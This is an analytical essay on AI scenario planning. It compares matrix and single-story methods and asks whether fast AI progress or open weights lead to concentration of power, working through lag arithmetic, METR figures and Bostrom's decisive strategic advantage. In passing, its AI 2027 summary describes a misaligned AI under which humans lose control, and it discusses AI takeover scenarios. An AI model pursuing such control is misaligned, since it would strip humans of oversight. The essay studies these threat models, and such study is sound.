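Weimer-Jehle proves that the method can still handle such cases, because every analysis with a finite number of outcomes has a matrix that reproduces it. That matrix may need extra factors, such as one for "fast progress with closed models". Ross and Ross used a simpler fix in one case, where their panel added a point to the influence of fast permitting on building the electricity grid whenever public acceptance was also high. Both fixes work only if somebody has noticed the interaction.

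### When one point decides

The method does not need the scores to be as exact as whole numbers can make them look. Weimer-Jehle shows that multiplying all the scores that affect one factor by the same positive number does not change the results. The experts therefore need to judge only the relative strength of the influences on each factor, and don't have to agree on what "+2" means in absolute terms.

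Near a tie, however, a small difference can still decide the result. The department's example has eight scores, so there are 16 ways to raise or lower one of them by a point. The runaway leader and common tool scenarios survive all 16 changes, but the crowded sprint fails in four and the closed shop in two.

Smaller errors can matter just as much. Suppose each score has its own random error, equally likely to be positive or negative. The crowded sprint depends on two totals that are both exactly zero, so each has an even chance of landing on the wrong side of zero. The scenario survives in only a quarter of cases, however small the errors are. That quarter measures how much the result depends on the exact scores, not how likely the crowded sprint is. The department could mark such a cell as "depends on the scores" instead of keeping or deleting it.

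The rule can also reject every combination. Suppose a concentrated field leads to strict competition enforcement, which disperses the field. Enforcement then relaxes, and the field concentrates again. None of the four combinations of concentration and enforcement is consistent, although the world must always be in one of them. Ross cites a 2022 criticism by Salo and colleagues that such consistency rules can leave few scenarios or none, and do not guarantee cautious estimates of risk. In this example the department would need to plan for the whole cycle, even though the rule rejects every combination in it.

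## The view that the matrix is an aid to conversation, and the single-story alternative

Some planners would keep the crowded sprint regardless of the scores. They think a matrix exists to make people discuss futures they would otherwise ignore, so including an unlikely cell does little harm and may help. Others drop the axes and write one detailed story in which each event follows from earlier ones.

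### Grid and frames

Ramirez and Wilkinson found that planners interpret the matrix in two ways, as a grid or as frames. A textbook chapter on methods for building scenarios, in the part headed *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, distinguishes the two by the labels on their axes. The poles are yes and no, or on and off, in a grid, and more and less, or darker and lighter, in frames. The chapter leaves the choice to the practitioner, but warns that on/off poles can easily lead to a good scenario, a bad one and a status quo one.

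The axis labels affect how dependent the axes can be before the matrix stops being useful. Suppose the department asks whether one or two developers will hold the best systems. If fast progress requires that they do, the crowded sprint is impossible and any story written for it is false. If the department instead asks whether the field will be more or less concentrated than it is now, a crowded sprint needs only a few more leading developers than today. That story is much easier to believe, but less striking.

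The same chapter recommends describing each pole with three or four phrases instead of one word, because this has produced the most interesting scenarios. The added phrases can also create dependence between the axes. If the department described "fast" as yearly leaps in capability, enormous computing bills and tight secrecy, it would already have described a concentrated field.

Ramirez later used "frame" more broadly. In *Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly*, Ramirez, Lang and Peterson (2021) describe scenarios as alternative frames for seeing an organisation's future surroundings, which help people challenge the organisation's assumptions. They hold that nobody can use probabilities when uncertainty is radical. If the purpose of scenarios is to challenge assumptions, the test of the crowded sprint is whether it changes how officials think, and a link between pace and concentration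 is not in itself a fault.

### The case for an odd cell

Wright, Bradfield and Cairns list three common aims of scenario work: understanding the causes behind events, challenging conventional thinking and evaluating strategy. An odd cell is well suited to the second aim. Officials who already expect fast progress to favour a few big companies will learn little from a scenario with a runaway leader.

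It can also help with the first. To write the crowded sprint, the department has to work out what could stop fast progress from concentrating the field. Stolen model weights, a much cheaper training method, or a law that made leaders share their advances might do it. Each is something to watch for or a policy to consider. Roth and colleagues quote a 1982 passage in which Wack told Shell that the purpose of scenarios was to generate options nobody would otherwise have thought of.

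A third argument concerns groups. Roth and colleagues also cite a complaint by Chermack and Coons that scenario planning has become a group exercise in which many people have equal input, so the results drift towards the average. A matrix reduces this drift a little, because the group has to write all four stories, including the one that nobody would have proposed. But the matrix was already the standard method when Chermack and Coons complained, so it can't reduce the drift much.

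Katzke makes a better argument in a 2024 review of scenario methods for AI risk, written for the research organisation Convergence Analysis. The review points out that factors can have combination effects, meaning that the value of one outcome depends on another. A planner who looks at each factor alone might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to difficult alignment. But if alignment is easy, AGI in five years might be better. The planner has to look at the combination to notice this, even if the combination is unlikely.

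Defenders of odd cells can also question the 0.10 that the department's experts gave the crowded sprint. Convergence Analysis reports that forecasts on one set of yes-or-no AI questions had a Brier score, the average squared error, of 0.207. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and perfect foresight would have scored 0. That record gives the department reason to hesitate before deleting a future based on one estimate.

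### A future that NASA's managers found unrealistic

Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarise González and Heracleous's study of a scenario set that its audience did not believe. In 2005 a new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of emerging commercial and foreign space capabilities. In one, the centre became an "integrator", linking NASA with commercial and international partners.

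Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, organised around destinations in space, as their earlier strategies had been. Yet the integrator idea began to enter discussions during and after the retreat. The centre later formed alliances with industry and appointed a chief technologist. In 2020, well within the twenty years, the private company SpaceX carried NASA astronauts to the International Space Station.

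The case supports both sides. The future that managers dismissed was the one worth discussing, but including it led them to reject the whole set, at least at first. This is only one case, and an insider with more than three decades at NASA led the study. Nobody can know whether the centre would have found commercial partners anyway. The scenarios also didn't form a matrix. Managers doubted a single development, whereas the objection to the crowded sprint is that two developments don't go together.

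### What readers infer from four equal boxes

Keeping an odd cell is harmless only if readers don't assume it is as likely as the other three. In *The Scenario Culture*, Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) report that in 2014 a manager at National Grid, the British network company, said it gave its energy scenarios no probabilities, but liked to believe that each was "equally plausible" and that together they formed an envelope containing the true future. Wheatcroft and colleagues reply that calling the scenarios equally plausible endorses the view that none is more likely than another.

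Suppose a reader of the department's matrix does the same and gives each cell 0.25. The department is considering an inspection service for a fast-moving field of many developers. The service would cost £20 million and prevent £100 million of damage in the crowded sprint, but do nothing in the other three cells. With equal weights, the expected saving is £25 million and the service looks worthwhile. With the experts' probability of 0.10 for the crowded sprint, the expected saving is £10 million, half the cost.

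A planner might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a decision rule that needs no probabilities. National Grid has used one called least worst regret. Regret is the difference between the cost of a decision and the cost of the best decision for the scenario that occurs, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

| | Regret in the crowded sprint | Regret in the other cells | Largest regret |
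|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the service | 0 | £20 million | £20 million |
| Do not set it up | £80 million | 0 | £80 million |

The rule would favour the service even if the chance of a crowded sprint were one in a million. If the department deleted that cell, the rule would favour doing nothing. So the decision depends entirely on whether an unlikely cell stayed in the set, which is a weak basis for a decision when somebody included the story to provoke discussion. Wheatcroft and colleagues consider the evidence for the rule weak. They also observe that anyone who leaves out a scenario because it is unlikely has already judged its probability.

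Planners will find it hard to avoid judging how likely the scenarios are. Convergence Analysis notes that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but that most strategies will work in some and fail in others. Planners then have to decide which group of scenarios is more likely.

Readers also infer that the matrix covers all the possibilities. Wheatcroft and colleagues say that scenarios often fail to do this, and that their probabilities are then ill-defined. Roth and colleagues make a similar point about a published matrix on digital transformation, whose axes run from proactive to laissez-faire public policy and from managing business processes to managing through community and collaboration. Roth and colleagues treat each of the four poles as a separate feature that a future may have or lack, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The matrix shows four of these and omits the other twelve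 without comment.

The count of twelve missing futures is probably too high. If the poles are real opposites, a future that has both is either a contradiction or a mixture of the two. But the matrix does leave out futures that have neither pole. A centrally planned socialist economy, for instance, would be neither laissez-faire nor proactive in the matrix's sense.

The department's matrix has the same kind of gap. The department defined a concentrated field as one or two developers and a dispersed one as a dozen or more, so a field of five fits neither definition. This gap doesn't show in the figures because the experts gave the chance of one or two developers and the department counted everything else as dispersed. The 0.10 for the crowded sprint therefore includes fast worlds with five leading developers, although the story is about a dozen.

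### Where an odd cell can stay

Wheatcroft and colleagues say a good scenario must be plausible, distinctive, consistent, relevant and challenging. The crowded sprint is distinctive and challenging, but it may not be plausible or consistent. Their example of consistency is a green-minded party that, if it won an election, would probably raise both emissions taxes and renewable subsidies. A matrix that crossed taxes with subsidies would need two stories in which only one of them rose, and the election could not explain either story.

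A workshop can handle such a cell because participants hear the doubts about it. Ramirez and colleagues stress conversation among people who disagree, and they mock the belief that a single afternoon can produce a useful set of scenarios. They also warn that scenarios published for "anyone" need significant reworking before they are relevant to any particular reader. A matrix made in the UK government's three-hour workshop gets less discussion than defenders of the method have in mind.

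Published scenarios often leave out the reasoning behind them. Chermack and colleagues describe a review of climate scenarios from 24 large Australian companies, most of which gave little detail on how they had built the scenarios or what they had assumed. A reader who sees only the finished matrix can't tell whether the team believed in a cell or kept it as a challenge.

The department could therefore keep the crowded sprint in the workshop and label its plausibility in the published version. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest ranking scenarios by plausibility where exact probabilities are out of reach, and the experts' figures would put the crowded sprint last. They also suggest reserving some probability for "something else", which would cover a future outside all four stories. But the department should leave a contradictory cell out of even the workshop, because participants cannot learn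 what would bring about an impossible future.

### One detailed story

A writer can also deal with dependence by using no axes. In August 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a history of the coming years. He wrote the most realistic account of 2022 that he could, then wrote 2023 as if that account were true, and continued this way to 2026. *AI 2027*, which he published with four co-authors in April 2025, used much the same method over shorter periods. The group repeatedly asked what would happen next until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again.

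In the notation of probability, each step is conditional on all the earlier ones:

P(whole story) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

A single story builds in the dependence between the axes. If fast progress makes a concentrated field likely, a writer who has just described fast progress will describe a concentrated field next. The writer has no empty cell to fill and can include feedback and delays that a matrix for a single date leaves out.

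The whole story is still unlikely. A story of ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, has about an 11% chance of happening in full. Wheatcroft and colleagues likewise say that any scenario that specifies an exact path for electricity prices is unlikely. An unlikely story can serve as an example, but readers can easily mistake a vivid one for a forecast.

Choosing the most likely next step each time does not always produce the most likely story. Suppose fast progress has a 51% chance, and the field is then 55% likely to concentrate. Slow progress has a 49% chance, and the field is then 90% likely to disperse. A writer working forward would choose fast progress and then concentration, a story with a probability of 28%. Slow progress followed by dispersal has a probability of 44%, but the writer rejected it at the first step. Starting again from the beginning, as *AI 2027*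 did, gives writers a chance to notice this.

The larger drawback of a single story is that readers can't see how strong each link is, so a weak link can look certain. If a story moves from fast progress to a runaway leader, the text would be the same whether its author thought concentration 55% or 99% likely at that point. The crowded sprint would be nearly as likely as the story told if the figure were 55%, but its probability would be negligible if the figure were 99%. A matrix can have the opposite fault of making a strong link look like no link at all.

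Readers also can't tell which links the ending of a single story depends on. *AI 2027* partly addresses this by having two endings, which split when the leading company's AI shows signs of misalignment. The company either races on and humans lose control, or slows down and humans keep control. This shows how much the outcome depends on that one decision. But the hopeful ending also requires the company's engineers to solve the alignment problem in the time they gain, and the story has no third branch in which they slow down and fail. One American company, the fictional OpenBrain, leads the field in both endings, so neither shows what fast progress would look like without a single leader.

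More branches would show more of the links, but ten yes-or-no branching points lead to 1,024 endings. Writers could instead give a probability for each step and name the one or two steps whose failure would change the ending most. Readers can also check parts of a story against what happened, and they can now do this for almost all of *What 2026 looks like*. Even if a story gets the sequence of events right, that would not establish that one event caused the next.

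### How the options compare

Convergence Analysis's review sorts scenario methods by how many factors they vary. The economist Anton Korinek varied only the time until AGI, and Anthropic varied only the difficulty of making AI safe. Each considered three outcomes, so combining the two factors would give nine scenarios. The review puts the limit for reasoning through combinations by hand at around four to six factors.

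Hua and Belfield reached that limit when they studied whether EU competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Their factors had 486 combinations, so to keep the task manageable they mostly assessed the law against one factor at a time. This method could not show how combinations of factors would affect how well the law works.

The review does not cover single-story forecasts, but they can be set beside the methods it does cover:

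| Approach | What it varies | Treatment of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek's timelines | One factor, three outcomes | Has no second axis, so any links are inside the stories |
| Hua and Belfield | Several factors, mostly one at a time | Mostly leaves it out |
| Two-by-two matrix | Two factors, four combinations | Gives every combination a story |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 factors, reduced to four scenarios | Infers links from survey ratings |
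| MTAIR graph | 26 main factors | Draws the links as arrows |
| *AI 2027* | One decision, two endings | Builds the links into the plot |

Convergence Analysis recommends using scenarios partly to find the right questions for forecasters. The department could do this by combining two of these approaches. It could write the runaway leader scenario as a detailed story, stop where followers start to fall behind, and ask forecasters how likely that step is. By the experts' figures, it is 80% likely. The crowded sprint would then appear as a branch with the remaining 20%, next to the event that would have to go differently.

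## Does fast AI progress go with concentration?

The department's experts put the probability of a concentrated field at 80% if progress is fast and 40% if it is slow. In effect, they assumed that fast progress favours whoever is ahead. Researchers have argued over this claim since at least 2014. Much of the argument is about how long followers need to catch up, and whether that time shrinks when the whole field speeds up.

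### How a fast leader might pull away

A developer whose AI is good at AI research can use it to build a better system sooner, then use that system to speed up research again. There is now some direct evidence of this. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying research at the AI developer Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

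Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers must be working. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. In her simple model, capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the software, so software has to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software research in turn needs labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, then

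rate of software improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment computing),

and labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models.

Money matters because it buys computing power. By the same formula, a follower with equally good AI researchers but a quarter of the leader's computing power for experiments would improve its software at half the leader's rate. According to the Government Office for Science, the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. If every advance needs a larger training run, fast progress will exhaust smaller developers' budgets sooner.

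Leaders can also keep their best models and methods to themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up.

None of this proves that a lead will grow. If followers' AI speeds up their research just as much a few months later, the ranking stays the same. The lead grows only if the leader has some advantage that followers can't soon obtain.

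### From decisive advantage to shrinking leads

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the strongest version of the claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) describes a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. In Bostrom's fast takeoff, AI goes from human level to far beyond it in minutes to days. If the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will finish this takeoff before the rival starts.

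Bostrom thought the leader could gain a decisive advantage even in a slower takeoff. According to a 2020 summary of the book's fifth chapter, he expected growth to become exponential after the "crossover", when the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and this would raise the leader's chance of such an advantage.

In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the same chapter, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that most improvements before the crossover come from the rest of the world, so rivals are presumably improving at a similar rate. In a comment, Paul Christiano accepted that very fast change would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

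He argued in part that a team with a budget of $1 billion that became 10,000 times as productive would do the work of a $10 trillion economy, which is still only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. The one exception he allowed was that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

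Christiano later defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That is still extremely fast by historical standards. He compared it to the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster, with many projects advancing together and trading with each other.

In August 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that picture but argued that one actor could dominate anyway. He reasoned that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could probably have taken over the world, so if progress is ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and an AI company could preserve one for a few years by keeping its discoveries secret.

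He soon found a mistake in the last step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead counted in secret discoveries with a lead counted in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, much as public research helps the leader and its rivals equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

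Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. This removes the main support for his original argument, but its conclusion could still hold in some cases. He still thought that if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for it to dominate. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. By the end, they disagreed more about companies than about states.

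### How followers catch up

Followers can imitate a leader that has shown something works, instead of exploring the alternatives themselves. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation works only if the follower can query the stronger model, so it does little to close the gap with a system that the leader uses only in-house.

Employees carry ideas with them when they change jobs, and some start new companies, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. But people change jobs at much the same rate however fast the technology advances. If a useful idea takes a year to spread this way, it will be much more out of date when it arrives if capability doubles every few months than if progress is slower.

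Theft can be quicker. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if it does, China could probably steal the training method and might steal the model itself. In *The free world must prevail*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner likewise argues that China has a clear path to competing unless American laboratories become much more secure. Stolen knowledge still takes time to use. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

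A government can also reach the frontier by taxing its whole economy to fund a project that no private follower could afford. This would make concentration less likely if several governments did it, and more likely if one government merged its country's developers into a single programme.

Secrecy also has a drawback for the leader. Christiano argued that a project that refused to sell its innovations would fall behind those that traded, because it would need ever more money and equipment from a booming economy. This argument is weaker than it was in 2019, because a company can now sell access to a model without revealing how it made the model, and keep a better one for its own research.

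### The arithmetic of a lag

A lag is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. Suppose capability doubles every d months, so that the leader's capability at time t is C × 2^(t/d). A follower on the same path but L months behind has C × 2^((t − L)/d). Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

2^(L/d).

METR measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Its older estimate, as *METR Time Horizons* recounts, was that horizons doubled every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. That is growth of about ten times a year instead of about three. The same lag is then worth much more:

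| Follower's lag | Advantage at a 7-month doubling | Advantage at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 |

This looks like a simple argument that speed concentrates power, but it assumes that the lag stays the same when progress speeds up. Kokotajlo's cars show that it may not. Suppose a follower starts six months behind, with capability doubling every seven months. What happens next depends on who speeds up, and how:

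| Change in pace | Lag afterwards | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 1.8 |
| Both reach a 3.6-month doubling through their own discoveries, the follower six months later | 6 months | 3.2 |
| Both reach it at the same time through shared discoveries | 3.1 months | 1.8 |
| Only the leader reaches it, and a year passes | 17 months | 5.6 |

In the last row, the lag is the time the follower would need at its old pace.

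Whether fast progress favours the leader therefore depends partly on how the lead is measured. When the discoveries are shared, the follower gets closer in months but stays equally far behind in capability. When each developer relies on its own discoveries, the lag in months stays the same and the capability gap grows. For a department that wants to know how soon a dangerous capability will spread to other developers, the lag in months is the more useful measure. If the department is worried that one developer could overpower the rest, the capability gap matters more.

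The unit also affects how many developers count as comparable. If the department treats two developers as comparable when neither is more than twice as capable as the other, a follower counts only if its lag is no longer than the doubling time. If four followers trail the leader by two, five, six and nine months, then at a seven-month doubling time four developers are comparable, including the leader. At 3.6 months only two are, which the department defines as a concentrated field, although no follower's lag has changed. Some of the dependence between pace and concentration would then come from how the department defined its axes.

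### What a ratio of task lengths leaves out

The estimates of doubling time are fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a six-month lag, an error of that size would put the leader's time horizon between 2.9 and 3.6 times the follower's. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects both developers equally cancels out of the ratio.

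The meaning of a ratio is much less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. An advantage of 3.2 means that the leader's model can do tasks 3.2 times as long, not that the leader is 3.2 times as good at research, let alone 3.2 times as powerful.

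Test results may also exaggerate the pace of useful progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If capability doubles more slowly in real research than in tests, a six-month lag leaves a developer less far behind than the table suggests.

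Even a real lead in research may not translate into military power, as Rodriguez argues about nuclear weapons in a summary of an interview on AI and deterrence. A country planning to destroy an enemy's arsenal needs to be almost certain of success, but it cannot test the attack on the real target. A strike that was 95% effective against 200 warheads would leave ten, enough to destroy ten cities. Without such a deterrent, a small military advantage can matter a great deal, so there is no single ratio at which a lead becomes decisive.

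### The frontier at the end of 2026

At least three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are working at or near the frontier. A field of three is neither concentrated nor dispersed by the department's definitions. The Government Office for Science expects frontier development to stay highly concentrated towards 2030, but many capabilities behind the frontier to become cheap and widely available. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is a related but separate matter.

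This is weak evidence for the coupling. A small group of developers led the field when horizons doubled every seven months, and a small group leads it now. High costs could explain the concentration in both periods. The clearest evidence that cost is not a permanent barrier comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese firm that in January 2025 released a model trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent.

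METR's estimates can't yet show whether Anthropic is pulling away from other developers. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic could be accelerating more than the rest, but according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two other explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate for Anthropic alone also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the data.

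Unreleased models make the gaps harder to judge. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that public models alone fit a single jump in capability with otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, so they can do more even with the same model.

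Release dates can therefore hide a lead. If a leader keeps a model to itself for h₁ months and a follower keeps an equally capable one for h₂ months, then

lag between releases = true lag + h₂ − h₁.

Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader, but the leader waits four months before releasing a model and the follower waits one. The public then sees a lag of three months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader seems to be ahead by a factor of 1.8 when the real factor is 3.2. If leaders withhold models for longer when progress is fast, the field will look least concentrated when the true gap is growing.

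### Early arrival and fast takeoff

"Fast progress" can mean that advanced AI arrives soon (a short timeline) or that change is rapid once it has arrived (a fast takeoff). The department's pace axis, which stops at 2030, combines the two. They may affect concentration differently, and some people expect one to increase it and the other to reduce it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a two-by-two matrix of timelines and takeoff speed. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest quadrant was short timelines with a slow takeoff, and that short timelines made a slow takeoff more likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning, though its two writers were not fully convinced.

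One part of the case concerns "compute overhang", meaning computing power that exists but that AI developers have not yet used. If the methods for building advanced AI arrived in 2040, after decades of chip-making, developers could apply an enormous stock of hardware at once, and capability would rise sharply. If the methods arrived while hardware was scarce, each advance would have to wait for more chips. By the same reasoning, a temporary ban on large training runs could make a later takeoff faster, because chips would accumulate during the ban.

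The rest of the case is that a few laboratories can coordinate a slowdown more easily than many can, and that the number of laboratories might grow as costs fall, followers catch up and employees leave to start their own. When Altman made the argument in 2023, the leading laboratories were all Western. That has changed as Chinese developers have come closer to the frontier, so this part of the case is weaker than it was.

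If the argument is right, early arrival would leave less time for new developers to enter, which would keep the field small. But it would also make takeoff slower, giving more developers time to take part before anyone gets far ahead. The net effect on concentration could be positive, negative or close to zero.

There are also good reasons to doubt that early arrival slows takeoff. One commenter replied that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so companies can't simply choose a slow one. And the ease of automating AI research could cause both early arrival and fast takeoff. If AI can take over research with few further breakthroughs, it will reach human level sooner and improve faster afterwards.

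Recent forecasts fit this last possibility better. The METR study was the largest reason Lifland and colleagues brought forward their forecast for AI that surpasses human AI researchers. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If the first milestone came in 2027, the second would have roughly even odds of following within a year. Evidence of automated research thus led them to expect an earlier arrival, but not a gentle takeoff. This is one group's judgement, and hardware could still slow progress.

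In Christiano's slow takeoff, imperfect AI already speeds up research and the economy before human-level AI exists. That tends to make human-level AI arrive sooner, so early arrival and slow takeoff would go together even if compute overhang played no part. The department could avoid much of this confusion by choosing one meaning of pace. Arrival date is the better axis if it is worried about how much time it has to prepare, while takeoff speed is better for judging whether followers can keep up.

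### What the two mixed worlds would need

The crowded sprint requires a dozen developers to progress quickly without any of them falling far behind. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and "comparable" defined as within a factor of two, none of the twelve could trail the leader by more than 3.6 months. Discoveries would have to spread in weeks. Enough companies or governments would have to be able to pay for training, because it had become cheap or because states were covering the cost. And no developer could have a private research AI far better than its rivals'.

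If the leader sold access to its best research model, or a law required it to share, that would largely meet the last condition. Without either, the crowded sprint would depend on several developers automating research at nearly the same time, which is possible but hard to sustain if one of them has much more computing power.

The closed shop has the opposite difficulty. If capability doubles only every 24 months, a follower six months behind trails by a factor of just 1.2, and it would have to be two years behind to trail by a factor of two. Slow progress gives imitators time to catch up, so something other than speed has to keep them out. Kokotajlo's review lists several candidates: incumbents can attract the best staff, collect more data as more people use their products, and lobby for regulations that raise the cost of entry. Control of the chip supply or a government monopoly would also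 keep imitators out.

These barriers are familiar from other industries, and the frontier is already small. The closed shop therefore requires less change than the crowded sprint, so the experts' figures, 0.20 for the closed shop and 0.10 for the crowded sprint, are at least in a sensible order. The Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios follow a similar pattern and include no crowded sprint. The only take-off scenario has narrow distribution, and Open Frontier, in which progress slows, has the widest.

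### Measuring the coupling

The most useful data would be a record of when each developer first had a system of a given capability, including systems it never released. The department could then check how lags changed as the doubling time fell. A simple way to summarise the result is to suppose that the lag is proportional to d^k, where k is a number to estimate:

- If k is 1, lags shrink in step with the doubling time and the leader's advantage stays the same.
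- If k is 0, lags in months do not change and the advantage grows.
- If k is negative, followers fall further behind in months as well.

Suppose followers trailed by six months when capability doubled every seven months, and by four months when it doubled every 3.6. Then k is about 0.6. The lag has shrunk by two months, but the leader's advantage has risen from 1.8 to 2.2. The mechanisms on both sides suggest that k is between 0 and 1, because some discoveries spread and others stay private, but automated research that only the leader has could push it below 0. There is better reason to expect fast progress to increase the leader's advantage than to lengthen the lag.

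A before-and-after comparison would not show that fast progress caused concentration. Developers also spent far more on computing over the same period, which could have both sped up progress and shut out followers. If so, slowing research without making it cheaper would do little to reduce concentration.

One way around this is to compare different skills at the same date. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. So the same companies with the same budgets are advancing at different speeds in different fields. If the leader's advantage has grown more in programming than in skills that improved at the old rate, that would support a link between fast progress and concentration. If it has grown equally in both, money is the more likely explanation. The test is imperfect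 because a developer may have chosen to invest more in programming than its rivals did.

The department would also learn a lot from a second study like METR's, carried out at a follower over the same months. If AI were speeding up the follower's research about as much as the leader's, it would give the leader no extra speed advantage to compound. Such a study could also estimate how much of each company's progress comes from its own discoveries. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader made only 10% of its discoveries in-house, and its lead in time disappeared. The closer the actual share is to 100%, the better a lead in time will hold.

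## Does openness lead to multipolarity?

A field is multipolar if several actors hold comparable AI power, so that none can dictate to the rest. The department might expect openness to affect how widely power spreads, because a lead in AI lasts only while rivals can't copy what produced it. Openness today mainly means releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone with suitable hardware can then download and use. In the department's example, open models always coincided with a dispersed field, which made openness redundant as an axis, but the scores were invented.

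### The case that openness spreads power

Bostrom (2017) gave an early version of the argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. By openness he mostly meant releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practical. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More actors can then run AI close to the state of the art, and the race to build the most advanced systems becomes tighter. Bostrom concluded that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of AI, or that a "singleton", a world with one decision-making authority at the top, will emerge.

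Part of his reasoning was that computing power is spread fairly widely among countries and is easy to buy, whereas a single laboratory can make a breakthrough in algorithms by luck. A single company is therefore more likely to gain a large advantage from a secret discovery than from owning most of the world's computers.

Bostrom also described an exception. If hardware is already plentiful and one missing idea would set off an intelligence explosion, openness makes a small group more likely to win, but there is still only one winner. In a closed race each developer has to make every discovery itself, which gives large groups an advantage out of proportion to their size. In an open race everybody draws on the same stock of ideas, and the winner may only have to add the last one. Suppose one laboratory has 100 researchers and ten others have 10 each. If a group's chance of winning a closed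 race is proportional to the square of its size, there is a 9% chance that one of the ten small groups wins. If its chance in an open race is proportional to its size, that figure rises to 50%.

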